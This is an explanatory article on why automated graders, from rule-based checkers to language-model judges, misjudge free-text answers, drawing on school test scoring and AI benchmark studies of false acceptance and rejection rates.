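# Why automated graders struggle to judge whether free-text answers are correct

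## What does it mean to grade a free-text answer automatically?

Automated grading means using a computer program to mark answers written by people or other programs. A program can easily mark a multiple-choice test because every possible answer is listed in advance. Free-text answers are in the writer's own words and can be anything from a phrase to an essay or a mathematical proof. They are harder to mark because two answers with hardly a word in common may both be correct. A grader is a program that labels or scores such answers for correctness.

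A correct answer to the question "Why are there seasons?" is that the tilt of the Earth's axis gives each hemisphere more direct light and longer days for part of the year. A pupil who blames the clouds is wrong. Another pupil writes that the tilt brings one hemisphere closer to the Sun. This is also wrong, because the tilt changes a hemisphere's distance from the Sun by only a few thousand kilometres in about 150 million, and the Earth as a whole is nearest the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. But the second answer gives the right cause and uses the right vocabulary, so a hurried marker might accept it. It is a plausible wrong answer, meaning one that reads like a correct answer but contains an error that makes it wrong.

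### Where graders are at work

Automated grading of free-text answers began in schools. In 1966 Ellis Page, an American education researcher, argued that computers could score essays, and two years later he published results from a program that did so. Commercial use began in the late 1990s. Texas, which now runs one of the larger operations, has used an automated scoring engine for written answers in its standardised test, STAAR, since December 2023. More than 3.2 million pupils took the reading papers in spring 2026, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). A spokesperson for the state's education agency said it uses the engine because scoring the essays by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

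Researchers who test AI models have the same problem of volume, because a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, can produce thousands of answers per model. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) asked each of five language models 1,617 questions and had another model, OpenAI's GPT-5, mark the short answers.

Graders also supply rewards in training. Training turns the grader's verdict into a number and adjusts the model to increase it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a training stage with roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Some rewards come from checks against a known answer and others from another language model's judgement.

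Researchers may use the same grader for both training and testing. The experiments in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, use the same checkers to compute rewards and to measure the trained model. A consistent error in the grader could then pass into the model and never show in its score. As a partial safeguard, the researchers had two more models from other families regrade the answers to questions outside the training domain.

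### The kinds of grader

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one by fixed rules. The strictest rule is exact match, which requires the two strings to be identical. Math-Verify, a widely used program for mathematics, tests whether two expressions are equivalent, so one half and 0.5 count as the same answer. Texas uses similar rules, not its scoring engine, to mark its shortest typed answers, which are a number, a word or a phrase. People then review the cases that the rules did not foresee. The state's education agency gives the example of a pupil who types "ferst" where the key has "first". After such a review in 2026, about 27,200 pupils gained credit, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026).

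Rules suit answers that can take only a few forms. An explanation of the seasons can be worded in too many ways to list, so some graders instead score how much an answer's words overlap with those of the stored answer. OpenAI's developer documentation lists text-similarity graders of this kind alongside string checks and graders that are themselves language models, though OpenAI is now withdrawing all of them.

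To build a classifier, a developer collects answers to a question, has people grade them, and fits a model that links properties of the text to the grades. The model then grades new answers. Early essay scorers counted things like words and subordinate clauses. Later ones started from a language model such as Google's BERT, but still needed hundreds of marked answers for every new question, as *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) recounts. For the seasons question, the developer would first have to collect several hundred pupils' explanations and pay people to mark them.

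Texas built its automated scoring engine from 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, as The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the agency tests the engine for each question on answers it has not processed before, and requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. The engine also attaches a confidence value to each score. Answers with low confidence go to a person, as do unusual ones, such as very short answers or answers whose vocabulary does not overlap with that of the training set. At least a quarter of all answers get a human score, which then replaces the engine's.

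A language-model grader doesn't need a set of marked answers for each question. Someone writes a prompt that contains the question, the answer and an instruction to judge it, and the model returns a verdict. These graders differ mainly in what else the prompt contains.

Automated graders most often compare a new answer with a reference answer, a stored answer that the grader takes as correct. In the selective-prediction experiments, a small model from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and replies YES or NO. Goloburda and colleagues give their grader more detailed instructions, telling it to accept synonyms, ignore capitalization and punctuation, and reject an answer that gives the right name together with a conflicting one.

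A rubric, a list of criteria that the grader checks separately, can replace or accompany the reference answer. For a question about what causes the seasons, the criteria might be that the answer names the tilt of Earth's axis, links the tilt to the angle of sunlight or the length of the day, and does not attribute the seasons to Earth's distance from the sun.

In reference-free grading, the grader has only the question and its own knowledge to judge an answer by. To grade an explanation of the seasons, for example, it must already know why they occur. Mathematical proofs are a natural case because a proof has no single final answer to compare with a reference. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) compares three prompts for judging proofs and reports that performance varied a good deal with the wording, though further training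 of the grader closed much of the gap.

Developers can also train a language model specifically for grading, but this does not always give better results. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares 13 language-model graders and Math-Verify on 168 mathematical answers. The specially trained graders stayed below 90% agreement, mainly because they marked too many correct answers wrong, while Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model given only a prompt, reached 92.26%. The test set is not a fair test of Math-Verify, because the researchers chose answers on which it and a language-model grader disagreed.

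### Counting the mistakes

The Texas engine awards points, up to five for an essay, and can be slightly off. A grader with only two labels, correct and incorrect, can go wrong in just two ways, and one study from 2026 gives a clear view of both. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected questions about South Korean fire-safety law from a government petition portal, together with the official replies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote answers to the questions, and GPT-4o also graded them. Its instruction was to accept an answer if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" next to the official reply. Two members of the research team marked the answers as well, with the official reply and the relevant law in front of them. The results, as shares of all the answers, were these:

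| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Grader rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Agreement is the share of answers on which the grader and people gave the same verdict, here 61.2% plus 27.1%, or 88.3%. The grader errs on about one in nine answers overall, but its errors are very lopsided, so the rate depends on the kind of answer.

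The false acceptance rate is the share of *wrong* answers that the grader marks correct. Here it is 0.9 out of 28.0, about 3%. The false rejection rate is the share of *correct* answers that the grader marks wrong, here 10.8 out of 72.0, or 15%. More than a quarter of the answers the grader rejected were correct. It would have given the model a score of 62%, whereas the human markers gave it 72%.

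The 3% figure is less reliable because it rests on less than 1% of the sample. Chae and colleagues print one of these false acceptances in full, but their two comments on it conflict. They fault the grader in one comment for passing an answer that didn't mention the Ministry of National Defense, then defend the same answer as sound in the other.

A grader and people will agree on some answers by chance. If the grader accepts 62.1% of answers and people accept 72.0%, both will accept 44.7% of the answers (0.621 × 0.720) and both will reject another 10.6%, even if the grader's decisions are unrelated to what the answers say. That makes 55.3% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With observed agreement of 88.3%, this gives (88.3 − 55.3) ÷ (100 − 55.3), or about 0.74. The kappa of 0.88 reported in the study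 measures agreement between its two human markers, not between the grader and people.

Youden's index, J, is 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. A perfect grader scores 1. A grader that accepts every answer scores 0, because its false acceptance rate is 1 and its false rejection rate is 0, even though it would agree with people 72% of the time on this set. For the statute-law grader, J is 1 − 0.03 − 0.15, or about 0.82.

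Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is the right number for choosing between graders, because agreement and kappa both move with the mix of answers in the test set. The statute-law grader shows how far. Suppose its two error rates stay exactly as they are and only the share of correct answers changes:

| Correct answers in the set | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | J |
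|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.6% | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 72% (the actual set) | 88.3% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 95% | 85.6% | 0.35 | 0.82 |

The kappas alone would make the last grader look far worse than the others, even though it is the same grader. Collot and colleagues give another example, in which two graders looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. One grader had 90% agreement but missed 36 of the violations. The other had 85% agreement but missed only 20, and it had the higher J.

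J also has a direct meaning for benchmarks. If a grader makes its errors at the same rates on two models, the gap it reports between them is the true gap multiplied by J. With the statute-law grader, models that truly get 60% and 70% of questions right would score about 52.3% and 60.5%, and a ten-point lead would look like one of eight. (How to correct a score for this comes later.)

### Which error costs more

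J weights the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate equally. That is reasonable for ranking models, but less so when one error does more harm than the other. In those cases, a single number is not enough.

In a school test, a false rejection immediately harms one pupil. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability said in a Texas Tribune article carried by KSAT that a couple of points can move a Texas pupil from failing to passing. She said this may decide whether the pupil graduates or has to take remedial hours. The pupil who wrote about distance from the Sun and got full marks is also harmed, because nobody corrects the mistake, but is unlikely to complain. When a Texas school asks for a rescore, the score can rise or stay the same but cannot fall, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Reviews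 therefore correct only scores that were too low.

Some graders for AI models have a similar bias by design. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first checks answers to search questions by exact match, then uses a language model to recheck only the answers that fail. The recheck recovers correct answers with unexpected wording. Because it can only turn rejections into acceptances, it lowers the false rejection rate but may raise the false acceptance rate.

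When a grader is used in training, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. A false rejection mostly wastes effort. If a grader rejects every attempt at a question, the model has nothing to learn from it, and *Olmo 3* drops such groups of identically rewarded answers from training. A false acceptance teaches the model something wrong, because training makes whatever earned the reward more frequent. A grader with 3% false acceptance and 15% false rejection is therefore much better for training than one with the rates reversed.

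Even a low false acceptance rate can be misleading, because it is an average over the wrong answers in the test set. Suppose 90 of 100 wrong answers about the seasons attribute them to clouds, and the other ten attribute them to Earth's tilt bringing a hemisphere closer to the Sun. A grader that rejects all of the first group and none of the second has a false acceptance rate of 10%.

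## Why does comparing an answer with a reference answer go wrong?

A grader with a reference answer needs no knowledge of why there are seasons. It only has to decide whether the pupil's answer amounts to the same thing as the reference answer, a problem researchers call answer equivalence.

Whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, accept both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as answers to the question of when the US flag gained its fiftieth star. If the question had asked for the exact day, only "July 4, 1960" would be correct. 2/4 and 1/2 are the same number, but a teacher who asked for a fraction in its lowest terms would accept only 1/2. Many rule-based checkers compare the two answers without processing the question.

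The result also depends on the reference, which may be wrong, out of date or only one of several right answers. In those cases, even a program that judged equivalence perfectly would reject some correct answers.

### Extract, normalise, compare

Suppose the reference is "1/2" and a language model ends a page of working with "The answer is 0.5." A rule-based checker extracts part of the text, normalises it and compares the result with the reference (Xin, 2026, *Where the Verifier Fails*). Any of these steps can cause it to reject a correct answer.

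A checker has to find the final answer before it can compare it with the reference. Researchers often tell models to put the answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical formulas, so that the checker can look for the box. A checker that looks for something else may extract the wrong text or nothing. When Xin wrapped correct answers in such a box, one checker accepted 75.1% of them and another accepted none. When the words "The answer is" came before the answers, three checkers accepted between 28.2% and 48.9%. Xin does not count these failures as defects, because some of the programs were not designed to extract answers, but a researcher who overlooks this will get a wrong score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports that the extraction method alone can shift a model's score on MATH, a widely used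 set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

Normalising an answer means removing differences that do not matter, such as extra spaces or a second LaTeX command for the same fraction. A checker that removes too little can reject a correct answer because of a full stop. In both settings Xin tested, Math-Verify accepted one half but rejected it when a full stop followed. Removing too much can change the answer. For example, deleting every space turns 1 1/2 into 11/2.

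Exact match compares characters, so it rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a real case in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The problem asked for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has it with probability 1/5. The reference was 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the checker rejected it because it expected a fraction.

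A checker that turns both answers into decimals would accept this one. But it needs a tolerance, because 1/3 has no exact decimal form, and a tolerance lets it accept wrong answers. One checker in Xin's tests accepts any number within one part in 10,000 of the reference. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. If the right count is 123,456, this checker would accept anything within about 12 of it. When the decimal comparison is inconclusive, the same checker uses algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equal, but the software cannot parse every expression. The checker crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of Xin's rewritten answers.

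A grader can mark a correct answer wrong if the list of accepted answers omits a valid synonym. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, test what language models know about English and Kiswahili, at the level that teachers of early reading need. During development they noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list. Three language models from different companies graded the answers, and the prompt allowed differences in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing but not synonyms. A majority vote could not fix the problem, because all three compared the answer with the same list. A native speaker of Kiswahili later reviewed the questions and added accepted answers to several of the lists.

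### Exact match and word overlap

Before language models took over much of the work, researchers usually scored question-answering systems with exact match and with F1, a measure of word overlap. Both ignore capitalization, punctuation and articles. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "the tilt of Earth's axis", a pupil who writes "Earth's axis is tilted" is right, but only two of the four words in each phrase match, so the answer gets 0.5. A pupil who writes "the length of Earth's axis" is wrong, but matches three of the four words and gets 0.75.

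In 2023 Kamalloo and colleagues showed that exact match was missing many correct answers. They put 301 questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection, to 12 systems and judged the 1,490 distinct answers themselves, without knowing which system had written each one. They found InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, and R2-D2, a system that looks up passages and draws short answers from them, equally accurate at 71.4%. Exact match scored InstructGPT at 12.6% and R2-D2 at 52.8%, because InstructGPT tended to write long statements, which almost never match a reference answer word for word.

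The researchers then sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. About half had the same meaning as the reference in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". A fifth were answers to questions with several possible answers. Another 15% were more or less specific than the reference, as when one gives the year the fiftieth star was added to the US flag and the other gives the full date. Word matching can also fail when two dates differ only in format. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, describe a reference of "8 September 2010" that it could not find in a sentence containing "September 8, 2010".

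Exact match still rejects many correct answers from newer models. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people label 141 answers from two recent models to general-knowledge questions as correct or wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

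### How much the mathematics checkers miss

Even in mathematics, where a program can calculate whether two numbers are equal, a checker can reject many correct answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, on Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems with reference answers. A small DeepSeek model answered each problem four times, and Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 of the answers that had a boxed result. Two language models regraded these, and the researchers counted as correct only the 87,000 (38.5%) that both models accepted. They checked 200 of those by hand and found one mistake.

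The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the model's answers as the paper's abstract presents it, so it isn't the false rejection rate. Four attempts at 250,000 problems make about a million answers. Even if the checker had accepted everything outside the 226,000, it would still have rejected about 10% of the correct answers (87,000 out of roughly 865,000). The true rate is higher if many answers had no box. In a much smaller test on 500 MATH problems, Cai and colleagues' rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none.

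Xin audited four checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them artificial, in ways that cannot change their value. Any rejection of such a rewrite is certainly an error, so the audit needs no people or second model to decide which answers are correct. It collected 307,420 verdicts, including some on answers that Xin had deliberately made wrong. The checkers accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8% of the harmless rewrites that Xin judged to be within their scope. The last two figures are for Math-Verify in two different settings, which gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. A published benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on a setting that researchers seldom report.

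The two audits disagree about the cause. Xin attributes 93% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting to spaces and punctuation, and argues that they are mostly trivial to fix. Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. They probably disagree because their test material differed. Half of the rewrites Xin tested on that setting changed only spaces or punctuation, whereas Xu and colleagues used answers written by a model, so their list is a better guide to the failures that occur in real use. Xin also warns that these variations are not equally common in real answers, so 53.8% is not an estimate of how often Math-Verify accepts a correct answer in practice.

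### Language models as judges of equivalence

A language model can recognise that "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" are the same man without a rule for initials. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how far this ability goes. They gathered questions with reference answers from 41 sources in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, and had 22 models answer them. At least two people marked each answer. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The questions are split equally among those answered with numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice options and short pieces of text.

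To build a harder set, 18 models wrote about 1.45 million answers and five language models graded them. Yan and colleagues kept the answers on which the five graders split three to two, and had people mark a sample. Of the 1,000 answers in the final set, 709 are wrong. The table gives the accuracy of some of the graders. Its first row is the accuracy of a program that rejects every answer.

| Grader | Ordinary set | Hard set |
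|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every answer | 50% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify | 66.95% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.25% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.15% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80% | 71.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained as a grader | 92.55% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.85% | 87.9% |

Half the answers in the ordinary set are correct, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1. J is about 0.92 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.34 for Math-Verify. The comparison puts Math-Verify at a disadvantage because it is a program for mathematics. It graded 85.6% of the numerical answers correctly but only 51.6% of the short text answers, hardly better than rejecting them all.

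The hard set needs more care. GPT-4o's 72.6% looks respectable until one sees that blanket rejection would earn 70.9%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B were also among the five models that selected the items. When five graders split three to two, at least two of them are wrong, so their average on such items could hardly exceed 60%, and their low scores are partly a product of the selection. The scores of gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, which took no part in it, are better evidence. (The paper's text gives 72.4% as the highest score on the hard set, but its own results table goes up to 87.9%.)

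Rule-based checkers also make some of these errors. When a question had several values as its answer, graders often rejected the right values if they were in a different order. They also rejected unsimplified expressions without working out whether they were equal to the reference answer. GPT-4o graded 94.8% of numerical answers correctly overall, but 87.1% of those with several values and 78.1% of equations.

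### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

The VerifyBench prompt tells the grader to judge answers only by the reference and not to work out the right answer itself. That makes sense when the reference is right, and most graders did 5 to 19 points worse without one, but any error in the reference carries over into the grading. Natural Questions gives "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, which Kamalloo and colleagues correct to "Mestizos". A grader that follows this reference wrongly rejects "Mestizos" and wrongly accepts "K'iche".

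Reference answers are wrong often enough to affect grading. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong and that 62% of a sample of database-query questions had annotation errors. They also describe a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately false labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually correct, because the references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

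Correct answers missing from the reference seem to cause more grading errors than false answers in it, at least for short factual questions. Wang and colleagues published a large set of answers, each labelled by whether it agreed with the reference. Feng and colleagues had two people look up the facts for 400 of them, with a third to settle disagreements. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled "incorrect" were factually correct, while about 4% of those labelled "correct" were wrong.

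Graders cannot fill such gaps by reading more carefully. In an earlier sample from the same set, Feng and colleagues had 26 answers that were labelled wrong but that people had found to be correct. Language models that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models also had facts retrieved from outside sources, the averages rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. The sample is small, but the size of the rise suggests that the graders had lacked information and had not simply misread the answers. Some references were also out of date, so correct, current answers got no credit.

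Retrieved facts did not always make grading more accurate. On answers that the reference labels counted as correct, Feng and colleagues' grader, which used retrieved facts, had an average error of 0.244, compared with 0.192 for a language model that only compared the answer with the reference. They conclude that matching answers to references is hard to beat when the references are complete and current.

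For some questions no reference can be complete. Kamalloo and colleagues mention "what is an example of a government monopoly in the United States?", for which the stored list lacked the US Postal Service, a good answer, and a question about when the next episode of the TV series *iZombie* airs, whose answer depends on the day someone asks it. When GPT-4 graded answers using the references, it still rejected 137 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed. It corrected most of the errors caused by differences in wording, but did about as badly as exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong references. Lelièvre and colleagues dealt with the problem earlier, by having reviewers drop questions that had more than one defensible answer.

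Graders can also wrongly accept an incomplete answer when a question requires several items. The only mistake Xu and colleagues found in their hand check was that both language models had accepted an answer with a missing part.

### Which way graders err

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because a correct answer can easily take a form that the rule's author did not foresee, while a wrong one seldom happens to fit the rule. When these checkers do accept wrong answers, it is usually because someone loosened a rule to accept more correct ones, as with Xin's tolerance of one part in 10,000. Requiring only that an answer contain the reference has the same weakness, since "it was never called Peking" would pass if the reference were "Peking".

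Language-model graders more often err by accepting wrong answers. On the 500 MATH problems, Cai and colleagues' language-model grader made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances, while the rule-based checker made 52 false rejections and no false acceptances. The 168 false acceptances are a third of all the answers and a larger share of the wrong ones. One was a garbled attempt at the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to 100. Yan and colleagues likewise attribute the surplus of wrong answers in their hard set to larger models' tendency to accept them. Huang and colleagues' comparison of rule-based and trained graders, discussed later, is consistent with this.

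Some graders, however, err mostly by rejecting correct answers. GPT-4o did so on the fire-safety answers, as did the language models that Feng and colleagues gave only the references. Of 624 answers, the model that gave a plain yes or no wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that whether a checker errs by accepting or rejecting depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it uses rules or a language model.

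The instructions probably account for some of this. Lelièvre and colleagues told their graders not to accept synonyms, so the graders behaved much like rule-based checkers and missed the same kind of answer. The VerifyBench prompt is more lenient and includes an instruction to ignore "irrelevant details such as units, symbols, whether or not to approximate". A grader that followed this literally would accept 5 miles when the reference is 5 kilometres.

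## Why does a plausible wrong answer pass as a correct one?

Whether an answer is correct depends on the question and the world as well as on its words, so the same words can be right in one case and wrong in another. A reader therefore can't tell from the words alone that an answer is correct, the way they can tell that it is polite or about astronomy.

Whether an answer is correct depends on the question. "Because the Earth is nearest the Sun" doesn't explain why there are seasons, but it does explain why the Earth as a whole gets about 7% more sunlight in early January than in early July. Correctness can also depend on which planet the answer is about. "The planet's changing distance from the Sun has a large effect on its seasons" is false of the Earth but true of Mars, whose more elongated orbit gives it about 45% more sunlight at its nearest point than at its farthest.

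Now suppose two pupils answer the original question. One writes that the tilt turns the northern hemisphere towards the Sun in June, so it gets more direct light. The other writes that the tilt brings the northern hemisphere closer to the Sun in June, so it gets more heat. The answers are similar in length and structure and share most of their words. To tell which is correct, a grader needs the fact that the tilt hardly changes a hemisphere's distance from the Sun, which neither answer states. A reference answer that names the right mechanism could be used instead, but the grader would still have to work out that "closer" and "more direct" are different mechanisms.

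The argument has limits, because some errors are visible in the text. A pupil who writes that the Earth's distance from the Sun never changes, and that summer comes when the Earth is closest, has made a contradiction that a reader can spot without knowing any astronomy. Wording is also some evidence of correctness, because pupils who understand a topic tend to write more about it and use its terms. A grader that relied on wording alone would therefore do better than chance on most sets of answers, and would do worst on plausible wrong ones. A language model is not confined to the wording of the answer, since its training text contained many facts about the seasons. So the argument does not rule out a good automated grader, but such a grader has to add knowledge to what is in the text, and plausible wrong answers pass when it adds too little.

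### Wording as a substitute for knowledge

A classifier learns whatever separated the right answers from the wrong ones in its training set, and that can include their length. In *A Transformer for SAG* (2022), Willms and Padó tested how far this goes in short-answer grading (SAG). They trained RoBERTa, a language model of the same type as BERT, on two collections of answers to science questions, Beetle from a tutoring program and SciEntsBank from ordinary tests. Given a student's answer and a reference answer, the model labelled the student's answer correct or incorrect. They then altered the test answers and recorded how the labels changed.

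Willms and Padó began by removing information from the answers. Deleting the nouns turned "there is a damaged bulb" into "there is a damaged", yet the SciEntsBank grader still accepted about half of the correct answers. Shuffling the words cut acceptance of correct Beetle answers by 30 points on questions from the training set, but by less than 5 points on SciEntsBank. Willms and Padó suggest that the results differ because many Beetle questions are about electrical circuits, where it matters what connects to what. The SciEntsBank grader made little use of word order, so it would presumably struggle with a student who puts the right terms into the wrong relation, as the pupil with the "closer" hemisphere does.

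Next, the researchers tested the effect of length by writing each answer out three times, which added no content. The false acceptance rate rose from 9.5% to 37.6% on Beetle questions from the training set, and from 25.5% to 51.3% on SciEntsBank questions from an unfamiliar subject. The researchers also strung together random words from the test answers. The Beetle grader accepted 2.5% of the short strings and 57% of the long ones, and the SciEntsBank grader accepted 4.5% and 67%. Correct answers in the training data were only a little longer than wrong ones, with a median of 54 characters against 41 in Beetle and 60 against 51 in SciEntsBank, but the graders had learned to strongly favor longer answers.

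At least one newer system does not have this weakness. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system built on a large language model by altering the answers it scored. Padding an answer with empty text did not raise its score, and duplicating text generally lowered it, though it had raised scores in older systems. Spelling mistakes had a noticeable effect only when more than 30% of the characters were wrong. Answers with short, simple words and sentences generally scored about as well as more elaborate ones.

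Three general-purpose models did less well in a study from the same year. The study appears in OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a project led from the University of Cambridge, and in a technical paper by Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. Students at three British universities volunteered 761 psychology essays written for their degrees. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each essay out of 100, and the researchers compared their marks with those the universities had awarded. British universities group marks into classes, with a First at 70 or above, an upper second from 60 to 69, and so on down to a fail below 40.

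The table compares a weighted average of the three models' marks with the human marks. (OpRaise's summary gives the range of class agreement as 35% to 65%.) The last column estimates how far off a marker would be if they gave every essay its university's average human mark. This estimate is based on the spread of human marks at each university and assumes that the marks roughly follow a bell curve.

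| University | Same class | Average gap in marks | Gap if every essay got the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | about 6.9 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | about 5.4 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | about 8.9 |

At Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, the models' marks were only slightly closer to the human marks than those a marker could have given without reading the essays. The models ranked the essays better than chance, but they bunched their marks towards the middle. On average, every model gave several points less to an essay that people had marked at 75, and several points more to one marked at 50. OpRaise tried 27 prompts per model, including some that warned against bunching, and the bunching remained with the best of them. Corsi and colleagues picked the best prompts by squared error, which favours marks near the middle, so the selection may have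 added slightly to the bunching.

The researchers also measured 33 features of each essay, including length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and use of connecting words. Every group of features had a small but statistically significant relationship with the models' marks, while relationships with the human marks were mostly negligible. Range of vocabulary was the best predictor of the models' combined mark, mainly because of Gemini and Claude.

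This does not prove that richer vocabulary caused the higher marks, because nobody tested rewritten versions of the essays. *Measuring What Matters* did alter vocabulary and found little or no effect, but with a different kind of answer and a different system. A single human mark also varies a good deal by chance, which weakens its correlation with vocabulary and everything else, and this could explain part of the contrast between people and models.

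Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found the same bunching in biology. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year essays of about 1,500 words on seven criteria. Both models generally gave higher marks than the academics had, but in a narrower range, raising the marks of weak essays and lowering those of strong ones. One model's mark differed from the academic's by 40 points out of 100, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). Repeated marks for the same essay typically varied by only about five points, so marking an essay several times would probably not have removed the error.

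Only one academic had marked each essay, and the researchers had picked essays to cover a wide range of those marks. This explains some of the pattern, because some essays got the highest marks partly by having a generous marker. Any second marker, human or machine, will tend to mark those essays lower, and will tend to mark the lowest-scoring essays higher for the opposite reason. But luck with markers does not explain why the models' marks were less spread out overall than the academics' marks.

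Essay quality also differs from correctness. An essay in which every statement is true can get a lower second because its argument is thin, and an essay with a factual slip can get a First. Markers disagree about quality, too. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between 0.47 and 0.93 for pairs of human markers on compulsory units in British psychology degrees, and their best model at Cambridge falls inside that range, at 0.67. The two essay studies are evidence that language models mark weak work leniently, and the Cambridge-led one suggests that wording affects models' marks more than people's. But neither study measures how often a model accepts a false answer, which requires questions on which experts can settle whether an answer is right.

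### Errors that the grader cannot detect

Mathematical proofs are useful for studying plausible wrong answers because an expert can judge whether each step is justified. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent olympiads and other competitions. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours checking 200 of the solutions and judged 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions met that standard.

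The researchers had 29 automated graders judge the solutions without a reference answer. The table shows five of these graders. The false acceptance rates are calculated from the two summary scores that Pandit and colleagues publish for each grader. For GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, the scores give only an upper limit on the rate.

| Grader | Wrong steps accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | J for steps |
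|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | at most 21% | at most 14% | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | at most 38% | at most 20% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 41% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 80% | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90% | 84% | 0.09 |

The weak graders marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrongly rejected only about 2% of the correct steps, so their low J comes almost entirely from accepting incorrect ones. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct graded 83% of the ordinary VerifyBench answers correctly, but it had a reference answer for each of those questions.

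The figures for single steps look worse than they might because the mathematicians counted a step as wrong if it followed from an earlier mistake, even when the step itself was valid. A grader that judged each step separately would accept many such steps. The figures for whole solutions avoid this problem because the grader needed to flag only one step anywhere in a flawed solution. GPT-4.1 still flagged no steps in about 80% of the flawed solutions.

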